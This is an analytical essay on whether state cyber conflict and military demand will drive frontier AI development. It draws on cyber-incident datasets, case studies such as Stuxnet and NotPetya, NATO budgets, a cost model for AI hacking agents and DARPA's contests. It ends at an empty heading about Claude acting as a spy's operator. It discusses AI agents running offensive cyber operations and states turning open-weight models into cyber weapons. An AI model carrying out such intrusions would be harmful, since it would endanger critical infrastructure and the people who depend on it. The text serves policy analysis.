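# Cyber Conflict Between States and Military Demand as Drivers of AI Development

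## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In cyber conflict between states, governments use computer networks to spy on one another or to disrupt or damage one another's systems. Armed forces and intelligence services carry out much of this activity, and groups they fund or tolerate carry out some of the rest. Armed forces and intelligence services now also buy artificial intelligence (AI), partly for work on computer networks. Several writers predict from these facts that cyber conflict will intensify over the coming decades, that military and intelligence services will be its main drivers, and that their demand will push the development of increasingly capable AI.

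That prediction contains five links, and any of them could turn out to be false:

1. Cyber conflict between states grows.
2. The conflict rewards more capable AI, so that a state with a better model attacks or defends better than a state with an adequate one.
3. States turn this need into money and contracts.
4. The money moves the frontier of AI beyond the point where commercial demand alone would have moved it.
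5. Rivalry keeps the cycle going, because one state's gains lead others to spend in turn.

Someone can accept most of this list and still reject the prediction. Cyber conflict might grow while cheap, ordinary software remains good enough to wage it. Governments might spend heavily on AI but buy only what the same companies already sell to banks, in which case militaries would matter only as customers. Even the start of the chain is open to doubt, since Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, judges that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected.

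The US Army plans as if better AI will matter a great deal. In April 2026 it held a war game with industry executives, set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against US military networks (Breaking Defense, 2026). The adversary used AI to launch wave after wave of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than a human defender could. The organisers gave the players that premise, so the exercise is evidence of what the Army fears but little evidence of whether the fear is correct.

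### Cyber operations and the flaws they use

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's systems. In espionage, the intruder copies information and tries to stay unnoticed. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a rival's infrastructure, such as a power grid, in peacetime so that the intruder can disrupt it in a crisis. Disruption means erasing data or shutting down a service.

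Ukraine experienced all of these within about a year. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, quotes Microsoft's account of the sequence. Russia-aligned groups began pre-positioning as early as March 2021. When Russian troops first moved towards the border, the intruders looked for targets that could yield intelligence on Ukraine's military and its foreign partnerships. By the middle of the year they were also targeting suppliers to get into other networks in Ukraine and in NATO countries. "Wipers", programs that destroy the data on a machine, followed in early 2022. Microsoft counted close to 40 destructive attacks on hundreds of systems, and more than 40% of them hit organisations in critical infrastructure. The early steps of spying and of preparing an attack look much alike to the victim, because in both cases an intruder gets in and stays hidden.

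Intruders often get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a repair that protects customers who install it from attacks using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not yet know of, so there is no repair to install. Finding one has usually taken a skilled person a long time, which AI could shorten. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, warn in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that malicious actors will probably soon have frontier models that can find previously unknown vulnerabilities.

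### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise reports and look for flaws in code.

An AI agent is an AI model that plans a multi-step task and carries it out with software tools. While a chatbot might explain how to search a network for weaknesses, an agent runs the search, reads the result and decides what to try next. According to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it's giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026), the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025) has offered its staff such tools since December 2025, and its leaders credit them with cutting weeks of work to hours. Criminals also have the tools, as the headline suggests.

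A military AI cyber agent is a fully autonomous agent, built for a state, that plans and carries out cyber operations. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) aims to draw attention to these systems. Public debate about military AI has focused on "killer robots", and research on catastrophic risks has focused on AI in nuclear command, so the cyber case has received comparatively little study.

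An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe, who founded the Meta team that tests frontier models for cyber capabilities, discusses how states will take open-weight models such as the Chinese GLM and Kimi and train them further into cyber weapons. If he is right, that is a problem for the prediction that cyber conflict will drive AI development, because a state that can turn a free model into a weapon can meet its need without paying anyone to advance the frontier.

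Technology is dual-use when it serves both civilian and military ends. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer in *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI. Its makers built it for commercial navigation, but because it let ships determine their longitude, European navies could soon reach nations they couldn't reach before. AI may likewise gain hacking ability from training meant for civilian purposes. In the scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), a fictional company trains a model to write code and browse the web so that it can speed up the company's research, and the same training makes the model "a good hacker".

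### From a cyberwar to a weapons programme

Alex Ray made the argument most directly in *My Cyberwarfare Concerns*, a short online list that he called disorganised and incomplete. Much of it is about why a large cyberwar would be hard to stop. The biggest targets belong to private companies, often multinational ones, so it is unclear which state an attack has struck. There is no equivalent of the Geneva Conventions to define what is out of bounds. Attackers also hide their role, which makes a ceasefire harder to reach, because a government that negotiates an end to a campaign may be admitting that it ran it. Ray concludes that cyberwarfare has many "ratchet-up" mechanisms and very few that de-escalate.

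He then connects this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. A large-scale cyberwar would give governments a reason to spend more on cyberweapons, and he thinks that the more they spend, the more likely one of them is to start a weapons programme aimed at AGI. He is not optimistic that such a programme would be safe. He also says he does not know how much of today's weapons budgets goes to cyberweapons rather than signals intelligence.

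A commenter shared the pessimism about safety but argued that the resulting weapons would not be too general, because people in a war want results now and would hack together existing techniques.

This reply now seems only partly right, because it assumes that existing techniques are narrow, which is much less true than it was. Pruet and colleagues observe that specialised functions are giving way to more general systems, and that gains in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together. A team in a hurry would therefore probably start from a general model today. Pruet and colleagues also allow for "spiky" AI that is extraordinarily capable in a few areas, such as cyber security, so a narrow weapon remains possible. The rest of the reply still holds. Ray's argument requires the team to build a more capable model, and adapting an existing one does not do that. The disagreement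 is therefore about whether wartime pressure leads to funding for new frontier models or only for new uses of existing ones.

### Does Washington always militarise a powerful technology?

Ray's mechanism requires a war, but Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that persuasion is enough. His essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, is mostly directed at activists who want to slow AI down. He argues that if they convince the US government that AI is the key to the future, it will drive research "for military purposes" instead of showing the restraint they hope for. He says the government has done this every time in the past hundred years that it became convinced of a new technology's importance. Landau-Taylor himself sees no good reason to think AGI is near, but his argument depends only on what officials do once they believe it is.

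"Every time" is too broad if the Human Genome Project counts as an exception, and it looks like one. Washington took a powerful technology seriously and ran it as medicine, largely with money from the National Institutes of Health. Readers on the forum LessWrong raised different objections when they discussed *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. One called the passage their biggest disagreement with the essay, and suspected that the idea of machines replacing humans appeals to more "smart nerds" than military people. Officers also spend their careers asking what could go wrong with a system under enemy attack, which might make them warier of AI than software entrepreneurs are.

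Another reader argued that the US government could not multiply spending on AI capabilities many times over, because that spending already rivals the military budget, but that it could multiply the tiny sum that goes to safety. "Rivals" overstates the comparison, since the reader's own figures put the military budget at about four times the AI spending. Still, the objection is right to question the step from military interest to faster development, because a government can be entirely militaristic about AI and have little power to speed it up.

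There is also some evidence that officials would not all react the same way. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a RAND exercise in which China launches a $200 billion crash programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and a US company then asks Washington for support. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate US progress or counter China's. Those who stressed safety leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantage. Good judgement is easier in a game than in a real crisis, but the split still counts against the idea that officials would react by reflex.

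Other writers want the militarisation to happen. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, has called for a new Manhattan Project to speed up military AI, which The Nation (2026) attacked as impoverished and naïve. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argue that existing US defence programmes cannot by themselves protect the country against AI-enabled threats, and propose adding entirely new elements. These recommendations may go unheeded, but they show that a supplier and a government laboratory are pressing for the money.

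### Eisenhower's warning

The usual name for this sort of pressure is the military-industrial complex, meaning the armed forces, their suppliers and the politicians who fund them, seen as a group with a shared interest in military spending. *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address* (1961) made the phrase famous. Eisenhower, a former general, gave the address on television on 17 January of that year.

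Eisenhower thought the arms industry was necessary, though people often remember his speech as an attack on it. Before the Second World War the United States had almost no arms industry, and civilian manufacturers could switch to making weapons when needed. The Cold War left no time for that, so the country had built a permanent industry. Three and a half million people were directly engaged in defence, and annual military spending exceeded the net income of all US corporations. Eisenhower feared "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". He also warned, in a less often quoted passage, that federal money might come to dominate the country's scholars and, conversely, that public policy might become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite".

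"Unsought" is the important word, and he explained it the next morning in *The President's News Conference*. He told a reporter that this kind of influence could grow naturally, without anyone intending it. Almost every magazine carried advertisements with pictures of Titan and Atlas missiles, he said, and people might come to believe that the country was engaged only in weaponry. The only remedy he could offer was an alert and informed citizenry.

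In 1959 Eisenhower complained to members of Congress about a "munitions lobby", while his critics were emphasizing a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the gap did not exist, but this became public only after the 1960 election. Demand for weapons can therefore exceed the need for them, and a rival's imagined strength can drive that demand as well as real strength can. Eisenhower's own nuclear policy had also helped nurture the military-industrial complex, according to the editor's introduction to the *Farewell Address (1961)* at Teaching American History.

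AI companies are in a partly similar position to the missile makers of 1961. The April 2026 war game included executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and other companies, some of which sell automated cyber defence. The Army wanted their advice on where to invest in it, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). This could happen without any scheming, because the companies have much of the expertise. People also move between the two sides. Jason Pruet, for example, is an author of both the Los Alamos paper and OpenAI's paper three months later. But the missile makers depended on government orders in a way that a company with a huge civilian business does not. The prediction also requires the military to influence what the companies build, which is different from the companies influencing what the military buys.

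### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that the military is the main driver of AI development, and the weak claim is that it is one driver among several. People switch between the two, and most of the evidence cited for the strong claim (contracts, war games, speeches by generals) would look the same if only the weak one were true.

The strong and weak claims differ on a counterfactual: when the same capabilities would have appeared without military demand. Under the strong claim they would have appeared much later or never, and under the weak claim a little later. Nobody can test this directly, but the order of events is a fair substitute for a test. Spin-off, in which agencies have a capability first and it then passes into civilian use, favours the strong claim. Spin-on, in which companies build a capability for civilian customers and the military adopts it afterwards,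 favours the weak one.

So far the visible cases look like spin-on. Axios reported that US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, has been building systems that let it swap between outside models regardless of vendor or country of origin. The White House was at that time negotiating for access to Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a private company also has the capability first, and its model is already good at hacking when the Pentagon slowly begins to expand its contracts for cyber work. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country.

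This test could mislead in two ways. First, agencies keep secrets. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication online, and hid it for years before it appeared in the open literature. A frontier model should be harder to hide than a piece of mathematics because training it takes so many chips and so much electricity. Second, governments can help AI companies without buying anything, and such help could advance the frontier without appearing in a contract. Participants in the RAND exercise, for example, often wanted to relax energy regulations, and they saw an opening to give AI companies classified data.

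The strong claim is also about the coming decades, so the order of events so far cannot settle it. It would be much stronger if companies began training frontier models for tasks that no civilian customer pays for, or if capabilities jumped above their commercial trend after a large military commitment. A major cyberattack would be the clearest test of Ray's version. He would be right if the emergency money went mostly into training new and more general models, and the commenter would be right if it went mostly into installing existing models on more networks.

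## Whether cyber conflict between states is growing, and who drives it

The prediction begins with growth in cyber conflict, which is hard to check because outside researchers know less about state cyber operations than the people who run them. Researchers rely on what victims, security firms and governments choose to make public. Several groups have built datasets from this material, each with its own rules for what to include.

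### How researchers count operations

The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data (DCID) covers cyber incidents between pairs of rival states. It excludes crime and counts an operation as one incident even when it involved many separate attacks. Version 2.0 covers 2000 to 2020. The Modern War Institute's announcement, *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, gives a total of 433 incidents, while *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) gives 429. In the announcement, 61% of incidents are espionage, 28% are simple disruption, and 10.7% are more serious damage to systems. The severity scale runs from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death), and no incident in the 21 years scored above six.

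The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) uses different rules. EuRepoC's *Methodology* requires that an incident be public, violate the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and have a political dimension. An incident has a political dimension if the victim was a political body, if a state or a political motive lay behind the attack, or if the case became a public political issue. Foiled operations count only if the intruders got into the network at some point (EuRepoC 2023). In February 2023, the project began to include every incident against critical infrastructure, whoever was responsible. A gang's ransomware attack on a power company would therefore be included if it happened in 2024, but in 2020 only if it had a political dimension. DCID would omit it in both years. Anyone comparing EuRepoC's yearly totals has to allow for that change, and for one of its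 files repeating an incident for each country it affected.

The third source is a tracker at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. According to CFR's *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, the tracker began with almost two hundred entries on incidents and hacking groups, going back to 2005. The staff identified sixteen suspected sponsor states. Most were familiar, but *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks* also lists Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Mexico as newcomers.

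### The trend, and how far to trust it

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) tracker shows the steepest rise. CFR's *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* reported 28 state-sponsored operations for 2017 and added Lebanon and Ethiopia to the suspected sponsors. Hoaxlines' *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022* puts the 2022 figure at more than five times the 2017 one.

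The recorded rise could reflect more operations, or a larger share of them being detected and disclosed. If that share were constant, however small, public cases would still show the trend accurately. But the share has not been constant. More companies now look for state hackers and publish what they find, and governments accuse one another in public more often. CFR's staff thanked two security firms, Trend Micro and ClearSky, for pointing out cases to add. For the true number of operations to have stayed flat from 2017 to 2022, the share made public would have had to grow about fivefold. That seems too much for better detection to explain, especially since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and several of that year's entries concern Ukrainian targets. The number of operations therefore probably rose, but nobody can say by how much.

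Delays in discovering intrusions distort the counts in the other direction. An intrusion that stays hidden for five years is missing from the data until it is found, so the most recent years look quieter than they were.

The datasets also depend on who does the reporting. Most of the outlets on EuRepoC's published source list are American and European media or security companies. The list includes the Russian firm Kaspersky's research blog and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, but no outlet from mainland China. An American operation against a Chinese ministry is therefore less likely to be recorded than a Chinese operation against an American one. DCID's makers worked with US Army Cyber Command and other agencies, and they concede that they can only moderate the resulting bias. In *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, Lucyshyn describes the existing data as fragmented,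 narrowly scoped or unclear in its methods.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, also recorded an increase. It handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. These figures do not depend on press reports, but they combine state operations with crime.

### Four operations and what they achieved

Counting gives a spy's copied inbox the same weight as a wrecked factory, so it helps to look at what particular operations did.

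Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. By most accounts the United States and Israel had built it to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The plant had no internet connection, so the program probably travelled in on USB drives. It used several zero-days to spread, then altered the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that the results were modest for the effort involved. Iran's enrichment slowed only briefly, and the attack had taken years of intelligence work and engineering that few states could manage. He concluded that cyber sabotage favours strong states, although many people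 had expected it to help weaker ones.

NotPetya was much cruder and far more destructive. In June 2017 officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, planted it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their data back by paying. It spread through company networks with the help of an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and it reached companies outside Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and even the Russian oil company Rosneft reported an attack. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Ukraine made no concession to Russia as a result.

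A Chinese state group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, including some on Guam, where the United States has major bases. The group mostly used administrative tools already installed on the machines, which leaves little for antivirus software to find. American agencies reported in February 2024 that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years. They concluded that it was pre-positioning for a possible attack, since most of these companies held little that a spy would want. The group is not known to have destroyed anything, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how well its access would work in a crisis.

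Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, carried out traditional espionage on a very large scale. It broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies, collected records of who called whom and when, and listened to some calls by people in politics. It also got into the systems that the companies maintain for court-ordered wiretaps. The operation succeeded in a way that NotPetya did not, because it obtained the information it was meant to collect.

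Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, a CFR report of September 2026, treat the kind of access Volt Typhoon gained as the main danger. They argue that China can now threaten systems the United States needs in order to fight and govern, and that American attempts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour. They want more offensive operations against Chinese hackers, which gives them a reason to emphasise the threat. But half of their explanation is American neglect: badly secured products, old equipment and weak rules. If they are right, measures such as replacing routers and making vendors liable for insecure products would remove a good part of the threat. Neither requires a better AI model, although they also want AI tools to harden software.

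### Ukraine and Iran

Cyber operations have now accompanied two large wars. On the morning it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on the American company Viasat's satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. As a side effect, a German wind-power company lost remote contact with 5,800 turbines. A senior Ukrainian official, Victor Zhora, first called the attack a huge loss of communications, but later said the satellite link had been a backup to landlines. In December 2023, after months inside the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, Russian hackers wiped thousands of servers and cut off about 24 million customers for days. The attack caused hardship but had no visible effect on the front.

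That fits an earlier finding by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, who compared the timing of cyber attacks with battlefield events in the fighting of 2014 to 2016 and saw almost no connection. Spying may have contributed more than cyber attacks did. Ukraine's security service reported in January 2024 that Russian agents had taken over surveillance cameras in Kyiv and used them to watch air defences during missile strikes. This would not count as a severe incident in any dataset, but it may have helped missiles reach their targets.

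The war with Iran followed a similar pattern. After the first American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had acted first, to degrade Iran's ability to see and communicate. Caine was describing his own side's work, and outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of jamming and bombs. The *Financial Times* reported that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and used them to learn the routines of senior officials' guards. Iran's side responded mostly by attacking less protected targets. In March, Handala, a group that Western researchers link to Iranian intelligence, claimed responsibility for an attack that wiped devices at the American medical company Stryker. In October, the news site Nextgov reported that officials suspected Iran of a series of cyberattacks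 on freezers at military bases.

In both wars, cyber operations helped the side that used them to find targets and sometimes to blind the enemy briefly, but they did not replace missiles. Generals who have used them at the start of one campaign will still want them for the next, and a modest military contribution can be enough to sustain funding.

### Constant contact

In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett give the best-known theoretical reason to expect more cyber conflict between states. They start from the fact that networks keep rival states in constant contact, whether they want it or not. Every software update also closes some vulnerabilities and opens others, so a state that waits will find that a rival has already used the flaws it failed to fix. A state can gain security from nuclear weapons by threatening retaliation and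 never having to act, but they argue that in cyberspace it gains security only by constantly finding flaws before its rivals do, removing intruders, and getting into rivals' networks to see what is coming. Each gain is too small to justify a war, but many small gains can shift the balance of power.

The theory has influenced practice. Goldman worked at US Cyber Command, which adopted "persistent engagement" as its approach in 2018. The theory also fits Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon well, since both groups gained advantages for years without provoking a military response.

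The theory that persistent action produces security has done less well as advice. If it were right, eight years of such action should have left China with less access to American networks. Ferren and colleagues find instead that American offensive operations disrupted individual Chinese campaigns but did not meaningfully reduce China's capacity. A defender of the theory could answer that the United States did too little, or that things would have been worse without the operations, and no available data could refute either answer. This hardly matters for the forecast, because two states that both believe the theory will keep operating against each other even if neither becomes safer.

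### The case that cyber operations achieve little

Thomas Rid's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) is the classic objection, though readers often mistake it for a claim that nothing is happening. Rid used Clausewitz's definition of war as an act that is violent, a means to an end, and political in purpose. He argued that no known cyber attack met all three conditions. States had used computers for sabotage, espionage and subversion, which are all much older than computers and often less violent when done online. Cyber conflict, in the sense that matters for military budgets, could keep growing even if Rid is entirely right about the word "war".

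Lennart Maschmeyer's objection is stronger because it explains why the effects are so often disappointing. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) he argues that an operation needs speed, intensity and control, and that improving one usually weakens the others. Hackers have to work through systems that someone else designed and can change at any time. To do serious damage they must learn how a system works, which takes time. If they hurry, they are more likely to make mistakes or get caught. If they aim for wide damage, it may spread to unintended targets. He tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later they used a more sophisticated program that had taken longer to prepare, and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. NotPetya had the intensity that these attacks lacked, but the attackers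 had less control over its effects.

The trilemma describes the limits of human hackers, so it may not be permanent. If AI agents can study an unfamiliar system in hours, attackers would lose much less control by moving quickly.

DCID supports the sceptics on coercion. It records a concession by the victim in only 2.8% of incidents, down from 4.5% in version 1.5. Those percentages equal about twelve concessions in each version, out of 433 incidents in the newer and 266 in the older, so the 167 added incidents brought no net increase in concessions. Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, had already complained that much writing on the subject drew exaggerated conclusions from a few observations. But most states that spy are not seeking a concession, and neither is a state that hides in a power grid to prepare for a possible war.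 The low concession rate shows that cyber operations are a poor way to coerce a rival, but states have other reasons to fund them.

Erica and Shawn Lonergan's *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) addresses a different fear, that one side's cyber attack will provoke a worse one in return. It gives several reasons why this has rarely happened. Retaliation requires access to the right network, which a state cannot get on demand. The damage is usually limited and often reversible. Using an access point also tends to expose it, so an intelligence service that was collecting secrets through it will resist. And because both sides can pretend that not much happened, leaders have room to back down. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and Cyber Command attacked an Iranian database as a substitute for escalation.

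On the record so far, secrecy has helped leaders avoid escalation at least as much as it has hindered ceasefires. This counts against Alex Ray's argument that cyberwarfare has many ways to escalate and few ways to de-escalate. But the record includes no war between nuclear powers in which one side used access it already had to power grids. The Lonergans' argument about access also weakens as more states gain it in advance.

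### Criminals do most of the measured damage

States are probably not the main driver of cyber conflict when measured by harm. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, though much of that was fraud in which nobody broke into a network. Single criminal intrusions can also reach the scale of state attacks. A ransomware gang's attack on Change Healthcare in 2024 exposed the data of about 190 million Americans and cost its parent company around $3 billion. The attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found espionage as a motive in 17% of breaches and money as the motive in most of the rest.

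The comparison is flawed, however, because the damage from criminals can be measured from invoices, while nobody knows what it costs the United States that a rival holds its officials' call records or has a foothold in its water systems. Estimates based on insurance claims count that cost as zero. A state also carried out NotPetya, which remains by far the most damaging single attack.

State and criminal hacking also overlap. North Korea steals to fund its government, and the FBI blamed its hackers for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Russia has long tolerated gangs that avoid Russian victims, and the US Treasury alleged in 2019 that Maksim Yakubets, leader of the gang Evil Corp, also worked for the security service FSB. Recorded Future's *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield* also describes "patriotic hacktivists", volunteers who attack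 their country's enemies and whose coordination with governments is unclear. It attributes most reported state activity to a "Big Four", but finds that hacktivists produce the highest volume of activity outside that group.

The division of labour between states and criminals matters more to the larger prediction than the totals do. States do most of the pre-positioning and have the most use for a zero-day they can keep secret for years. Criminals mostly want quick money from whoever has weak defences. Hospitals, carmakers and banks buy a lot of cyber defence because of these criminals, and AI companies can sell to those customers without military involvement. So if criminals do most of the damage, much of the demand for AI in cyber defence would exist even without armed forces.

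### NATO's tenfold increase

Budgets are another measure of how seriously governments take the conflict. NATO's spending on cyberdefence has risen tenfold, an official told DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*. The alliance is also using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) cites Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, for an increase in annual cyber spending from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. This must be the alliance's own spending and not the sum of its members' budgets, since the Pentagon alone spends more than $10 billion a year on cyber activities. The article gives no starting year, so the growth rate is unknown. If spending rose tenfold over three years,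 it more than doubled each year, but the same rise over fifteen years would be about 17% a year.

NATO's own cyberdefence spending is also small compared with its members' defence spending. In June 2025 the members agreed to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP within a decade, of which 1.5 percentage points may go to indirect needs that include cyber security, according to The Record, a cyber security news site. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that core defence spending by the European members and Canada grew by nearly 20% in 2025. That spending totals hundreds of billions of dollars, roughly a thousand times what NATO itself spends on cyberdefence.

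To explain the increase, Ellermann-Kingombe named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the main sources of the threat. He also said that AI might shorten the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use, which could once be years, to hours or minutes. According to InternetUA, OpenAI announced in November that NATO would use its models to find vulnerabilities and respond to incidents faster, and NATO also works with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET. Here rivalry between states leads to demand for AI, as the prediction requires, but the demand is for models that a company was making anyway.

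### What a forecast over decades can rest on

It would be a mistake to extrapolate from the growth in the CFR tracker's figures between 2017 and 2022. At that rate, the number of publicly known state operations would pass 100,000 a year by 2042, which is implausibly high.

The incentives are a better basis for a forecast, because they have outlasted several changes of technology. Spying through networks costs less than running agents abroad, and states that get caught have rarely been punished severely. Each year, more of what a state would want to steal or switch off is on a network. The number of states suspected of sponsoring cyber operations has also risen, and states seldom close a hacking unit once they have built one. All of this holds whether or not cyber attacks win wars. It supports a fairly confident forecast that espionage and pre-positioning will continue at a high level for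 decades, and a less confident one that they will grow.

Better defence could still prove that forecast wrong. Ferren and colleagues do not expect even their full programme to keep China out of American networks, but they think it could make those networks far more costly to attack. States might then run fewer operations or spend more on each one, and only the datasets would show a decline.

Destructive cyber conflict is much harder to predict. It tends to come in bursts around wars and crises, as in Ukraine and Iran, so predicting more of it largely means predicting more wars. In the twenty-one years DCID covers, nothing scored above six out of ten for severity, so a forecast of steadily rising severity needs a reason why the next twenty years should differ. The most obvious reason would be AI, if it removes the shortage of skilled people and time that has kept most attacks small.

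## What AI changes in cyber attack and defence

The supply of skilled labour limits cyber operations because intruders must make many decisions that ordinary software can't. They have to work out what the target's network contains, find a way in, move from the first machine to the ones that matter, and understand those well enough to copy the right files or cause the intended damage, all without alerting anybody. People with these skills take years to train, private companies compete for them, and each can attend to only a few networks at a time, so a government that doubles its budget can't double its operations in the same year.

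An AI agent supplies part of this labour. If one copy of an agent can do an operator's job, its owner can run a hundred copies for a hundred times the computing bill, without recruiting anyone. But people still choose the targets, and an agent working over the internet could not have reached an isolated plant like the one at Natanz.

### What a successful operation costs

A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

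cost per success = (hours × wage + computing) ÷ chance of success

Dividing by the chance of success accounts for failures, since an attacker who succeeds one time in four pays for four attempts on average.

Suppose that a human team attacking a well-secured company network needs 100 hours per attempt at $100 an hour and succeeds half the time, so each success costs $20,000. These figures are invented, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has estimated that a much easier simulated network would take 20 human hours. Suppose also that an AI agent needs one hour of supervision at the same rate and $168 of computing, the median cost in one of AISI's tests. Each attempt then costs $268. If the agent succeeds as often as the team, each success costs $536. The agent would still be cheaper than the team if it succeeded only once in 74 attempts.

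*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that an AI agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker for attackers to profit from it. Attackers are willing to fail repeatedly, and when attempts are cheap, they need only a few successes.

However, states often can't risk failing repeatedly, because an intelligence service can lose a zero-day or years of access if an attempt is detected. The last column of this table is based on an assumed loss to the attacker of $50,000 per failure.

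| Attacker | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success | Cost per success if failures cost $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | $10,000 | 50% | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Good agent | $268 | 50% | $536 | $50,536 |
| Weak agent | $268 | 5% | $5,360 | $955,360 |

The weak agent is good value for a gang that doesn't care about detection, but it is by far the worst choice for a spy service, which would save about $905,000 per success by using the good agent instead. A state that wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to want a better model, not just more copies of a mediocre one. The strength of that reason depends on what agents can now do.

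### DARPA's two contests

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Seven machines competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in a set of programs, repair its own copies and attack its opponents' copies. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. The programs ran on a stripped-down operating system that DARPA had created for the contest, which made the task far easier than it would be with ordinary software. Mayhem then played in a hacking tournament against human teams and came last. The finalists relied on automated program analysis and could do nothing else.

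DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, tested how well fully autonomous systems could find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest by researchers at Georgia Tech, Texas A&M and elsewhere, describes it as the largest competition of its kind so far. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semi-final a year earlier, systems had found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists' systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

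The 54 flaws are a combined total for seven systems, so anyone using only one would have found fewer. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. But the systems' ability to find flaws carried over to real software. DARPA later offered the finalists further prizes for work on important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in it, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

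In the second contest, unlike the first, the teams combined older analysis methods with language models that companies had already built for general use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the final at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models and the rest on other computing. A military agency paid for the contest and the prizes, but not for the development of the models.

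### Claude as a spy's operator

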